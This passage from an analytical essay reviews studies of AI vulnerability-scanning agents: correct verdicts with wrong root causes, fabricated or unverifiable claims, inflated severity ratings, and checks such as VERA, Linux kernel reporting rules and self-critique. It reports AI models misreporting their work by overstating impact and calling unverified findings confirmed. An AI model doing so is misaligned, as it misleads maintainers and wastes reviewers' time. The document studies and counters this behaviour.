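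People's explanations have a similar weakness. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain a choice by naming a plausible cause rather than observing the real one, so they are right mainly when the real cause is also obvious. They concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

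Likewise, a plausible exploit path in a report is weak evidence that the agent traced the code. The reviewer still has to compare the explanation with the code, as researchers have now done for several thousand explanations.

### Right verdict, wrong cause

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu and colleagues gave ten models the code for 114 known vulnerabilities, both before and after repair, along with related code such as the functions that call the vulnerable one. The models had to return a verdict and fill in a field called "root_cause", so the test included a small justification requirement. GPT-5 compared each entry with a reference explanation that human experts had verified. An entry counted as wrong if it named a different cause, pointed to the wrong variable or check, left out an essential link or was too general. Experts reviewed 400 of these grades and disagreed with 9% of the "wrong"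 ones and 1.5% of the "right" ones.

Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong explanation. The share was 34.6% when the prompt contained only the code and 26.1% when it also named the type of weakness to look for. The total includes some correct "safe" verdicts, whose reasoning was not graded, so the share among correct reports of a vulnerability may be higher. Grok 4, one of the strongest of the ten models tested, gave a wrong explanation for 39 of its 128 correct verdicts when it had only the code. The models range from GPT-3.5 to Grok 4, and current models may do better.

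In one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined code that copies a network address with the function strncpy. In one branch, this copy reads past the end of the memory it should read. A few lines later, the code writes out the result with another function, sprintf. The model correctly reported a vulnerability but attributed it to sprintf and described the use of strncpy as "good practice". A developer who followed this report would probably rewrite the sprintf line and leave the bug in place.

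Lu and colleagues sorted the wrong explanations into 12 types. Most came from misreading the code or from faulty logic, especially ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as an existing check. Invented variables and function calls were less common. Many of these explanations are therefore not confabulations under the definition used here, because they misinterpret real code. Requiring line numbers would not expose them, since the lines exist.

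The explanations also depended on superficial features of the code. The team took 100 small test programs and changed details that don't affect what they do, for instance by renaming variables or adding code that never runs. They scored the models with a version of the F1 score that counts a vulnerability as found only if the explanation is right too. When the prompt contained only the code, the average score fell from about 53 to 27 out of 100. When the prompt named the type of weakness, it fell from 62 to 48. (These averages follow from the published scores.)

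*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. Two security experts read what GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemma 4 26B and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 64 functions and their repaired versions. Each original function had a use-after-free bug, which means that the program uses memory it has already released and that other data may now occupy. Between 46% and 60% of the verdicts were right, where guessing would give 50%. The models named the correct type of bug for only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions, and they called both versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of the pairs.

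Between 19% and 34% of the answers relied on claims that nobody could check from the code provided. For example, Sonnet 5 judged one Linux function safe on the unverified assumption that other code always calls it with valid data, which it described as "an accepted kernel convention". Sonnet 5 also cited outside knowledge, such as past vulnerabilities, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. According to the abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts come with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the paper's table of results doesn't include that figure.

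### An explanation in separate claims

Hu and colleagues propose replacing free prose with a form, the Structured Reasoning Record. Their tool, VERA, has the model fill in the record and then checks the entries against the code. The form suits bugs that arise when a program handles memory in the wrong order. At any moment, a piece of memory is unassigned, allocated (in use) or freed (released). A use-after-free bug is any use of memory in the freed state.

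The paper's main example is a short function called evict_entry, which removes an old entry from a cache, a store of data that the program may need again. It works as follows:

1. The function looks up the entry and obtains a pointer to it, called e. A pointer is a variable that holds the location of a piece of memory.
2. It calls cache_remove, which deletes the entry's key from an index but does not free any memory. An outdated comment beside the call wrongly describes it as removing the entry itself.
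3. It lowers a counter, e->refs, that tracks how many parts of the program still use the entry. If the counter reaches zero, the function frees the entry's name and then the entry.
4. It writes the entry's name to a log. This is the bug, because the function has just freed the name.

The model relied on the comment and concluded that cache_remove had freed the entry in step 2, and that reading the counter in step 3 was therefore a use after free. Its verdict and bug type were correct, but the location was wrong. A developer could move the cache_remove call to a later line in response, and the function would still log a freed name.

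The record divides this explanation into four blocks:

- Scope: The model lists the relevant pointers, their starting states, the operations on them and any aliases (different pointers to the same memory). Here it listed e as allocated, cache_remove as freeing it, and the reading of the counter. It left out both real frees and the later use of the name.
- Trace: The model lists the possible paths through the function and the change of state at each step. It recorded that e changed from allocated to freed at cache_remove, and that the program then read the counter.
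- Property audit: The model gives a judgement for each type of bug. It marked use-after-free as present.
- Conclusion: The model gives its verdict and the type of bug that justifies it, in this case "vulnerable" and use-after-free.

The record lists the mistaken claim about cache_remove as a separate entry, so a program can compare it with the code, whereas in prose a reader could take it for a minor remark.

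### Eight checks on each record

VERA runs eight checks, most of them in ordinary program code that gives the same answer every time. Two rely mainly on a language model because they require judgements about meaning that cannot be made with simple rules.

| Check | What it catches | Performed by |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Variables or operations that are absent from the code or missing from the record, and impossible starting states | Program |
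| Assumptions | Claims about other functions or project habits that the code does not support | Model |
| Paths | Steps on a path that the model never declared | Program |
| Dead code | Steps in code that can never run | Program |
| Trace coverage | Operations that the model listed under scope but left out when it traced the same variable | Program |
| State changes | Changes that break the rules for memory or come in the wrong order | Program |
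| Aliases | Changes recorded for one pointer but not for another pointer to the same memory | Model |
| Verdict | Conflicts between the trace, the judgements and the conclusion | Program, with one question to a model |

Three of these checks catch mistakes in the record for evict_entry. The scope check flags that the record omits the frees and the use of the name, which are the lines that contain the real bug. The assumption check flags the claim that cache_remove frees the entry, and the state check flags the same step because nothing in the code shows that this call frees memory. All the checks test only whether the model's claims fit the code and each other, not whether the function is vulnerable.

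### Planting errors to test the checker

A checker also needs testing, but nobody has a large collection of explanations with every error marked. Hu and colleagues therefore used mutation testing, a software engineering method in which testers insert known faults into a program to see whether its tests detect them. The team took records by Sonnet 5, preferably ones that had passed every check, and altered each in one of 13 ways. A script might delete a step from the trace, make the record refer to a path that doesn't exist, or reverse the verdict. Knowing what it had changed, the team could count how often the right check caught the error and how often other checks raised false alarms.

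The checks on paths, state changes and verdicts caught every planted error. The scope check caught between 53% and 68%, depending on the type of bug, and the trace check between 59% and 71%. (The paper's text gives 91.5% for the trace check, which does not match its table.) These checks rarely raised false alarms. When a language model performed all eight checks on the same records, it did worse in most cases. GPT-4.1, for example, caught at most half of the planted errors in state changes and reported an invented error in at least one sound record.

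VERA was much less reliable on unsupported assumptions and aliases. It caught 20% to 55% of the planted assumptions with GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3, and 90% to 100% with Mistral Large. For aliases, the range was 17% to 100%. Hu and colleagues consider neither check reliable and left both out of their later analysis. This is a serious gap for a justification requirement, because an unsupported assumption is often a precondition that nobody has verified. The program can confirm that a function call exists, but it can't confirm a claim such as "other code always passes valid data".

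Mutation testing shows only whether a checker catches the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. To see whether these kinds were realistic, the team asked three models to describe, in their own words, the flaws in 3,000 unaltered records. All but 21 of the 41,365 flaws fitted the eight categories. But models also did this labelling, and they disagreed about how common each flaw was. The study reports no human review of the errors that VERA flags in ordinary records, so we don't know how many would matter to an expert.

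### Flawed records behind right and wrong verdicts

Hu and colleagues then ran VERA on records from six models, including Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models examined vulnerable and repaired versions of C and C++ functions, covering five types of bug. Five models produced a usable record at least 97% of the time, and the sixth, Nemotron 3 Nano, did so about 75% of the time. The table gives the share of records that failed each of the six checks used in this analysis.

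| Check | Records with a correct verdict | Records with an incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 51% | 48% |
| Paths | 23% | 22% |
| Dead code | 0% | 0% |
| Trace coverage | 31% | 31% |
| State changes | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict | 64% | 59% |

The two columns never differ by more than five points. The researchers conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons, which fits the results of *Beyond True or False*. But if records with correct verdicts fail about as often as those with incorrect verdicts, a failed check is almost no help in judging whether a finding is real. The researchers suggest that analysts could use VERA to filter out hallucinated reports, but these results do not support that use. Some failures may also come from incomplete explanations rather than false ones. A model that omits an irrelevant pointer from the scope block fails the scope check even if the rest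 of its explanation is true.

The same caution applies to another prominent result. Of 1,468 functions that all six models examined, 103 were safe but every model called them vulnerable, while only 37 real bugs were missed by every model. For 98% of those 103 functions, VERA found an error in the reasoning. This is not strong evidence that the checks catch false findings, because 98% is only slightly above the usual rate. The paper's comparison with other judges implies that VERA found errors in at least nine of every ten records overall.

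The paired functions give better evidence of what causes the false findings. In 32.3% of 777 pairs, the records for the vulnerable and repaired versions contained exactly the same errors. This suggests that the models often react to the general look of the code and build a trace to fit, which is consistent with the research on pre-committed answers. The results for unreleased resources, such as files that a program opens and never closes, suggest another cause. The models flagged 75% of the functions that had this bug and 73% of those that did not. The code that releases a resource is often in another function, which the models could not see. Some of their records also contained release operations that do not appear in the code.

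Hu and colleagues also compared VERA with a language model that judged free-form explanations as a whole. This judge found no fault in 86.8% of the cases in which VERA's program-based checks found an error. In one case, the record from the model being checked set a pointer to "null" (pointing at nothing), used it in the next step and still declared the function free of that type of bug. VERA caught the contradiction, while the judge approved the analysis. But the judge read a free-form explanation and VERA read a separate record by the same model about the same function, so some errors may have been in only one of the two texts. The paper's table of agreement between the judge and VERA also implies a lower miss rate, roughly 60% to 80% depending on which model acted as judge.

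### Does the structure make explanations more accurate?

The structured record makes errors easier to find, and it might also prevent some by forcing the model to track each step. But Hu and colleagues did not compare the verdicts or explanations that the same models gave with and without the record, so their study cannot show whether the record made the models more accurate.

Lu and colleagues did make such a comparison while developing a remedy called DAGVUL, in which the model writes its reasoning as numbered steps. The starting steps may contain only facts from the code, such as the size of a piece of memory. Every later step must name the earlier steps it depends on, which must already be written. The final step either confirms a vulnerability, with a full exploit path, or argues that a check makes the code safe, so the model has a proper way to report that it found no working path.

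The team tested the format on 114 pieces of real code, half of them vulnerable. The table shows how models did when the prompt asked for the format, without any special training. As before, scores are out of 100 and require both the verdict and the explanation to be right. Each cell gives the score with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, then with the linked steps.

| Model | Prompt with code only | Prompt that names the weakness |
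|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.7 → 60.4 | 63.9 → 67.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Reasoning | 67.2 → 66.1 | 69.2 → 68.4 |
| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B | 39.6 → 35.9 | 51.7 → 51.6 |
| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B-Reasoning | 39.6 → 45.8 | 52.1 → 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Reasoning | 45.8 → 69.4 | 67.5 → 65.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.7 → 74.6 | 71.1 → 68.4 |

The score rose in five of the twelve comparisons and fell in seven. Most changes were only a few points, which could easily be chance with 114 samples. The exception was Qwen3-30B-Reasoning, which gained almost 24 points when it had only the code but lost two when the prompt named the weakness. Asking for a more rigorous structure did not reliably produce truer explanations.

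Training helped more. The researchers first trained two small models on about 8,000 worked examples in the linked format. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for both complete chains of steps and correct conclusions. With only the code in the prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 60.4 using the linked format before training and 71.0 after, compared with 58.1 after reinforcement learning with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. When the prompt named the weakness, the trained Llama3.1-Nemo-8B scored 78.9. This was slightly above the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose best score under that prompt was 76.1, with similar past cases added.

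The trained model also became more cautious. With only the code in the prompt, Qwen3-8B correctly identified and explained 33 of the 57 vulnerabilities and made three false reports. A version that had learned from worked examples of ordinary reasoning identified 49 but made 46 false reports. (These counts follow from the published percentages.) A company that pays staff to review every report may prefer the first model, even though it found 16 fewer vulnerabilities.

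These experiments gave each model a fixed selection of code. In a small exploratory test, Lu and colleagues also tried two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which could search the repository themselves. With the basic prompt and no training in the linked format, the agents scored 78.5 and 81.4, higher than any score in the table. The underlying models may account for part of this lead, but the result fits the Tencent study's finding that access to more code helps.

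## Are impact and preconditions overstated even when the bug is real?

An agent can find a real bug, explain its cause correctly and still mislead the reader about how much it matters. Severity ratings are a convenient way to measure this because each rating combines impact and preconditions in one word, and reviewers usually assign their own rating, which can be compared with the agent's.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports how reviewers assessed findings from Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 2026, the reviewers, most of them at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed 1,587 as real but agreed with a high or critical rating for only 1,094. The other 493 real bugs had inflated ratings, and the remaining 165 findings were invalid. Inflated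 findings were therefore about three times as common as false ones in this group.

### How far reviewers lower the ratings

The disclosure dashboard that Anthropic updated in November 2026 has a more detailed comparison. It covers 1,868 findings that Claude models reported and outside firms reviewed. Each row shows how the firms rated the findings to which Claude had given a particular rating.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
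|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The two ratings match for 88.0% of the findings. For comparison, in *Beyond Automation*, the study of 40 penetration testers, two human experts independently rated 128 findings on a five-level scale and agreed on 89.8%.

But when Claude disagreed with the firms, it usually rated the finding higher (169 times, compared with 56 lower). This is partly because "critical" is the top of the scale, so a critical rating can be too high but never too low. The pattern also appears in the 1,222 findings the firms rated high, where Claude could miss in either direction. Claude had called 110 of them critical and 33 medium. "Critical" was also its least reliable label. The firms agreed with it in 170 of 302 cases (56%), so a company that works through its list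 from the top would start with the ratings most likely to be wrong.

The table probably understates how often Claude overrates severity. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms lowered only 4% to medium or low, whereas in May the share among real bugs was 31%. Newer models may rate severity better. But the table includes only findings that Anthropic has reported to a project or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes high and critical ones, so a bug that a firm has downgraded to low is less likely to appear.

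The ratings fell further when the projects' maintainers gave their own. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Echo, a company that sells software supply chain security, compared Mythos Preview's ratings of 27 published vulnerabilities it had found with those of maintainers and independent scorers. The model had overstated 13 and understated one. It had rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating. The sample is small, but the direction is the same as in Anthropic's own data.

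OpenAI's March 2026 product announcement, *Codex Security*, reports that the rate of findings with over-reported severity fell by more than 90% during a trial with customers. It gives no starting rate, so the fall could be from 50% to 5% or from 5% to 0.5%. It also reports that false positives fell by more than 50%. During the trial, OpenAI improved how customers describe their product to the scanner. This may have helped with severity in particular, but OpenAI does not separate its effect from that of the other changes. OpenAI and Anthropic are both reporting on their own products, although outside firms supplied the second rating in Anthropic's case.

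### Preconditions that already amount to a breach

One of the downgrades in Echo's count shows how a missing or misjudged precondition inflates a severity rating. The model found a bug in Temporal, a program for running long business processes, and rated it critical, describing an attacker who could control other customers' processes. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10. According to Help Net Security, the attacker must already control an area of the system that holds a privileged internal credential, and can then reach only processes whose identity is known.

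The other bug, a real counterpart of the file-download page, is in MinIO, storage software that can run across several machines. When one machine requests files from another, the receiving machine does not reject the sequence for "the folder above", so the caller can read files outside the storage folders. Claude rated this critical, an outside firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium. The public advisory, GitHub's *MinIO vulnerable to Path Traversal via msgpack Body in `ReadMultiple` Storage-REST Endpoint* (2026), gives as the reason that the caller needs the cluster's root credential, the secret that the machines use to identify each other.

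Anyone who holds that credential already controls the storage system, so the bug's impact is only the extra access it gives. The attacker can read other files on the machine, such as private encryption keys or the data of other customers who share the same account. If MinIO runs with full system privileges, as its official container did by default for years, the attacker can read any file on the host. Stolen keys also keep working after the owner changes the root password. This impact is real, but much smaller than if someone without the credential could read the same files.

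Some reporters skip this subtraction altogether. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, defnull describes the pattern from the side of a maintainer who receives such reports. (The name belongs to Marcel Hellkamp, author of the Python web framework Bottle, as Hellkamp's *Contact* page confirms.) The reporter assumes an earlier breach, or assumes that someone has broken the rules for using the software, and then blames the software for what follows. The post gives four examples:

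- A web server publishes the files in a public folder. If somebody has placed a link to the system's password file in that folder, a visitor can read it.
- A framework lets developers add their own headers to a web page's response. If a developer copies unchecked user input into a header, and the server software also ignores the standard and passes on invalid characters, an attacker can insert headers.
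- A server loads signed cookies with a Python module called cPickle. If the signing key leaks, a malicious cookie can run code on the server.
- An internal function fails on malformed text. The reporter claims that an attacker could use this to take the service down, but the proof of concept calls the function directly, bypassing the checks that normally surround it.

The cookie example shows how to do the subtraction. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the visitor's browser. The server signs it with a secret key so it can detect changes. When the cookie comes back, the server checks the signature and then loads the data into Python objects with the cPickle module. cPickle can run code hidden in the data it loads, so it is safe only for data from a trusted source.

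Without the leaked key, an attacker can't produce a valid signature, so a server that checks the signature before loading the data will reject the malicious cookie, and there is no impact. An attacker who has the key can forge cookies whichever module the server uses, which may be enough to impersonate anyone on a site that identifies users by cookie. If the server uses cPickle, the attacker can also use forged cookies to run code. An accurate report would therefore say that using cPickle makes a leaked key more harmful, not that it gives attackers a way into the server.

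defnull allows an exception for cases like this. If a real bug drastically increases the impact of another common one, the project should fix it, though an ordinary public issue is usually enough and a CVE number is not necessary. Keys do leak, so the cookie report may deserve a fix even though its severity is wrong.

The reporter in this example stated the precondition, and "the signing key has leaked" would have been a complete and truthful entry in a form's preconditions field. The error is in the impact, which includes damage from the leak itself. The administrator-only report on the download page was inflated for a different reason, which was that the agent left a condition out. To catch the error here, a form would also need fields for how the condition could come about and what the attacker could already do once it holds.

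The post ends with a checklist that covers both:

1. Ask for a proof of concept that shows the whole attack under realistic circumstances, or for real examples of how the preconditions could arise by accident or through an attacker's actions. If nobody can explain a precondition, don't assume it.
2. If the preconditions involve insecure settings or careless use, look at the documentation and the default settings, which should be clear and secure. A missing check for a user's mistake is not automatically a vulnerability.
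3. If the preconditions involve an earlier breach, remove everything that is outside the project's responsibility and rate the impact again. Sometimes the precondition is worse than the finding.

In defnull's experience, AI tools produce such reports most often when asked to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. defnull does not count how often this happens and chose the post's four examples, but other recipients describe the same thing. GitHub is tightening its definition of a complete report after an increase in AI-assisted submissions. According to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*, many of these submissions have no proof of concept or depend on unrealistic attack scenarios.

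### The Linux kernel's rules for AI-assisted reports

Linux kernel developers responded to the same problem with written rules. In May 2026, the developer Willy Tarreau proposed a section on AI-assisted reports. Tarreau (2026) explains in *Documentation* that people who submit AI output without checking it often leave out context and speculate about impact, which costs maintainers time. Jonathan Corbet, who passed the change on for Linux 7.1, wrote in the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'docs-7.1-fixes'* that he wanted it out quickly "on the theory that some of the bug reporters might actually read" it.

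Under the rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, every security report must contain four things:

- the affected version of the kernel
- a description of the problem, with traces that show it happening and the reason why it is a problem in the kernel
- a reproducer, meaning a way to trigger the problem and to confirm that it has occurred
- the conditions on which the bug depends, such as settings, permissions or timing

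These items appear in an earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation, from before the section on AI was added. The list has no separate field for impact. According to the new section, many AI-generated reports "go to great lengths inventing theoretical consequences", and reporters should keep to verifiable facts. Its example of such a fact is "this bug permits any user to gain CAP_NET_ADMIN", the privilege to change the network configuration.

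So the developers want less speculation about impact and more evidence they can test. A maintainer can test the claim about CAP_NET_ADMIN by running the reproducer from an ordinary account and checking which privileges the account has afterwards. A further paragraph about what an attacker might do with the privilege, such as intercepting traffic or reaching other machines, gives the maintainer nothing to test and repeats what they already know about every bug that grants it. The reporter should therefore describe only the impact that the reproducer demonstrates, and put the effort into making the reproducer work. If a tool can't produce a working one, the rules advise readers to seriously question whether the report is valid.

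The rules also cover length. AI-generated reports tend to be so long that the affected files, versions and impact are hard to find, so the developers want a summary and the critical details first. A justification requirement that adds a page of argument to each finding would make those details even harder to find.

### A written standard for impact

A factual statement of impact is not enough to show that a bug is a vulnerability. "The kernel crashes" can be true and verifiable, but whether the crash counts as a vulnerability depends on who can cause it. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, a second part of the Linux kernel documentation, sets the standard for deciding this. It lists the protections that the kernel guarantees and the types of problem that do not count as vulnerabilities.

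| Cause of the crash | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user runs a program | Vulnerability | Users without special privileges must not be able to bring the system down |
| The root user writes to a privileged device | Regular bug | Root already has full control |
| An administrator mounts a maliciously crafted disk image | Regular bug | Mounting requires privileges, and administrators are responsible for what they mount |
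| Someone connects a fake USB device that breaks the device specification | Regular bug | The driver assumes that devices follow the specification, unless its documentation promises otherwise |

An agent that fills in only an impact field would write "kernel crash" in all four cases. If it had to name the guarantee that the bug breaks, it could do so only in the first case. The developers therefore tell reporters to have their AI assistant read the threat model before continuing.

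The threat model also makes the subtraction in the cookie example a general rule. A bug that allows one violation only after another has already occurred is a weakness, not a security breach. The threat model excludes bypasses of the kernel's extra layers of defence when nobody can show an exploit path. It also excludes attacks that take far more resources than the result is worth, such as building a working keyboard emulator to retrieve seven bytes of leftover memory.

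The Linux kernel's security team has found that most of the bugs it receives are ordinary bugs that reporters mistook for security bugs because they didn't know the threat model. This covers both human and AI reporters, and the kernel documentation gives no count, but the finding comes from the people who read the reports. These are inflated findings rather than fabricated ones, because the bugs are real but the reporters overstate their importance.

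However, a written threat model records what the developers have decided to be responsible for. The companies and groups that package Linux for users have their own threat models, which may differ. For example, a crash from a crafted disk image might well count as a vulnerability on a desktop system that automatically opens a stranger's USB stick. An agent should therefore name the threat model it used, so that a reader with a different one can rate the finding again.

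### Stating what nobody demonstrated

The two password-reset reports from *Beyond Automation* show that one instruction can change how a report describes a flaw's impact. Both testers used the same model and software on the same flaw in JumpServer, a program that staff use to log in to a company's other machines. The first report claimed an account takeover that nobody had demonstrated, while the second, at the tester's request, stated that exploitation was incomplete.

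The difference affects the rating because the study's scale gives eight points for complete control of a machine and one point for security information without demonstrated exploitation.

These two cases are encouraging, but they are not an experiment. The second tester knew that the exploitation was incomplete and told the model so. The model only had to write this down, not work out for itself how far the attack had gone. A general instruction such as "state which steps you have not demonstrated" might work less well when nobody checks the answer.

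Testers in the study also got corrections by asking for a check instead of supplying the answer. A third tester ran the model's proof of concept, told the model it had failed, and received a corrected version with updated technical details. The second tester, who gave the instruction about JumpServer, also asked the model to review its own report. The model noticed inconsistencies, ran the test again and changed the description of the exploit. Both corrections followed a new run of the test.

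Findings labelled "confirmed" can also be false or overstated. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, received the results of a Mythos Preview scan of his project that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. CyberScoop reports that human reviewers found that four were false positives or had no effect on security, and that the fifth was of low severity. An evidence field would be more useful than such a label if it made the agent write what it ran, what happened and which steps of the exploit path it had only inferred.

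### Real bugs that are hard to demonstrate

Strict rules about impact can also hide serious problems. Some bugs depend on two events that rarely coincide, or on hardware the reporter doesn't own. Under the kernel's rules, an issue that cannot be reproduced is by definition not exploitable. This is practical for sorting reports but too strong as a factual claim, because an attacker with more time or skill may succeed where the reporter failed.

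Attackers can also combine bugs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions that the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks saw Mythos Preview combine low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits. If reviewers mark a bug down for every precondition that another bug would have to supply, they will call each later bug in such a chain a mere weakness, although the attacker needs all of them.

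Agents can also rate impact too low. Of the 438 findings that Claude rated medium or low in the November comparison, the outside firms rated 38 (9%) high or critical. An agent told to report only high-impact problems would have left out those 38, and no reviewer could have corrected their ratings.

The kernel's developers avoid much of this loss by being strict about what counts as a vulnerability and more lenient about what people may report. They want to hear about problems that the threat model excludes where the kernel could do better, and they handle these as regular bugs. For example, leaked memory addresses are not vulnerabilities, but the Linux kernel documentation still requires people to report them and developers to fix them. Reporters who aren't sure whether a bug qualifies should report it privately, because the security team would rather receive a borderline report than miss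 a vulnerability. This advice is hard to reconcile with the rule that reporters must treat any bug found with AI as public, because several people often find the same bug on the same day.

An agent's instructions can make the same distinction. If told to "describe only the impact you have demonstrated", an agent that has caused a crash and suspects that an attacker could also run code would report the crash and note the suspicion separately as untested. The instruction "report only findings whose impact you have demonstrated" would instead remove any finding whose impact is unproven, and the findings that DeepSec's models discarded show that many such removals would be mistakes.

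The first instruction leaves more findings for people who already have little time to review them. Anthropic says human review limits how many bugs it can disclose, and some maintainers have asked the company to slow down. Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer, is quoted in CyberScoop as calling a bias toward speculative findings reasonable in a tool for exploring code but "ruinous" in a queue that people must work through. Putting findings with no demonstrated impact in a separate list would keep them out of that queue without deleting them, and each project could decide how much time to spend on them.

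## Does it help to have a model check or attack the finding?

People cannot review every finding, so many systems have a model check them first. How much this helps depends largely on what the checker sees. In the download-page example, the agent wrote its false report without opening the helper function that makes the page safe. A checker given only the report can judge whether the argument is coherent, but it would need to open the code to find the helper.

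### Self-critique in the same session

The simplest check takes place in the conversation that produced the finding:

1. The agent reports the finding.
2. A person or a script asks it to review the report and list any problems.
3. The agent keeps, changes or withdraws the finding in response to its own criticism.

This checker sees everything the agent has read and written, including the original mistake. It starts from an argument that the finding is real.

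*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested self-critique on exam-style questions. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of school maths problems at first, 91.5% after one round of self-critique and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had found gains, but their experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. Without the correct answers, a model cannot reliably tell which of its answers need changing, and GPT-3.5 changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

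They also explained why another team had found that self-critique improved results on a constrained writing task. The request for criticism had described the task more clearly than the original prompt. When they put the clearer description in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8, and self-critique lowered the score to 75.1. This is one more reason to tell an agent from the start that it must justify its findings.

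These were models from 2023. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, investigated why self-critique fails by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own half-written answer. The "blind spot" is

1 − (recovery rate for the model's own errors) / (recovery rate for the user's errors)

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's recovery rate when an error is in its own answer instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% in its own answer has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training, so these models often had the knowledge to fix an error but did not use it on their own text. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

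This suggests telling the checker that the finding is someone else's work. But the 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest.

Newer results on unaided self-critique are mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), revision raised Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy on a causal inference test from 74.0% to 78.3%. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do, because the stronger models' errors are harder to fix.

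### Verification questions answered without the draft

Chain-of-Verification, a method that Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, hides the draft during the most important step:

1. The model writes a draft answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft.
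4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

A model can get facts wrong when writing a list even though it answers correctly when asked about them separately. For example, one model listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but when asked where Clinton was born, it correctly answered Chicago. On list questions of this kind, only about 17% of the names in Llama 65B's drafts were right, but when asked about each name separately, the model answered about 70% of the questions correctly.

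Checking worked better when the model couldn't see its draft while answering its own questions about it. When the model wrote short biographies, an automatic fact-checker found support for 55.9% of the facts in the drafts. The figure rose to 60.8% when the model wrote and answered its questions in one prompt that included the draft, and to 63.7% when it answered them separately, without the draft. Adding a step that explicitly compared each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%.

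The wording of the questions also mattered. On another list task, precision (the share of listed names that were right) was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. The researchers noticed that models tend to agree with a claim in a yes/no question whether or not it is true. For the download page, a model asked "Does the page fail to check the file name?" may agree and repeat the error. To answer "What happens to the file name before the server opens the file?", it has to follow the code to the helper.

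The method also removed correct content. On the birthplace questions, the best version cut the average number of wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The model answered its questions from memory, and *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that without outside data a model may confirm its own mistakes. A scanning agent can avoid this by answering from the code, though none of these experiments tested that.

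### Review in a fresh session

A third procedure hides the agent's whole working process:

1. The agent writes its report.
2. A script copies the report, and access to the code, into a new session.
3. A model there, often the same one, reviews the report without seeing the conversation behind it.

The reviewer cannot rely on the first agent's unstated assumptions, but it also lacks anything useful the agent learned and did not write down.

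*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared this with other kinds of review on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6 and each with five planted errors. The same model then searched for errors under four conditions. Precision here is the share of reported errors that matched a planted one.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
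|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review, same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Second review, same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the text | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session, text only | The text | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

A fresh-session review clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single same-session review could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper reported that second lead as a finding. Song later excluded one run because most of its text also appeared in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that a model had produced it. With that run included, the lead would still have looked significant. The reviews also differed in language, with the fresh-session ones in English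 and the same-session ones in Korean. The safest reading is that a second review of a finding is better done in a new session.

### Extra rounds and a different model

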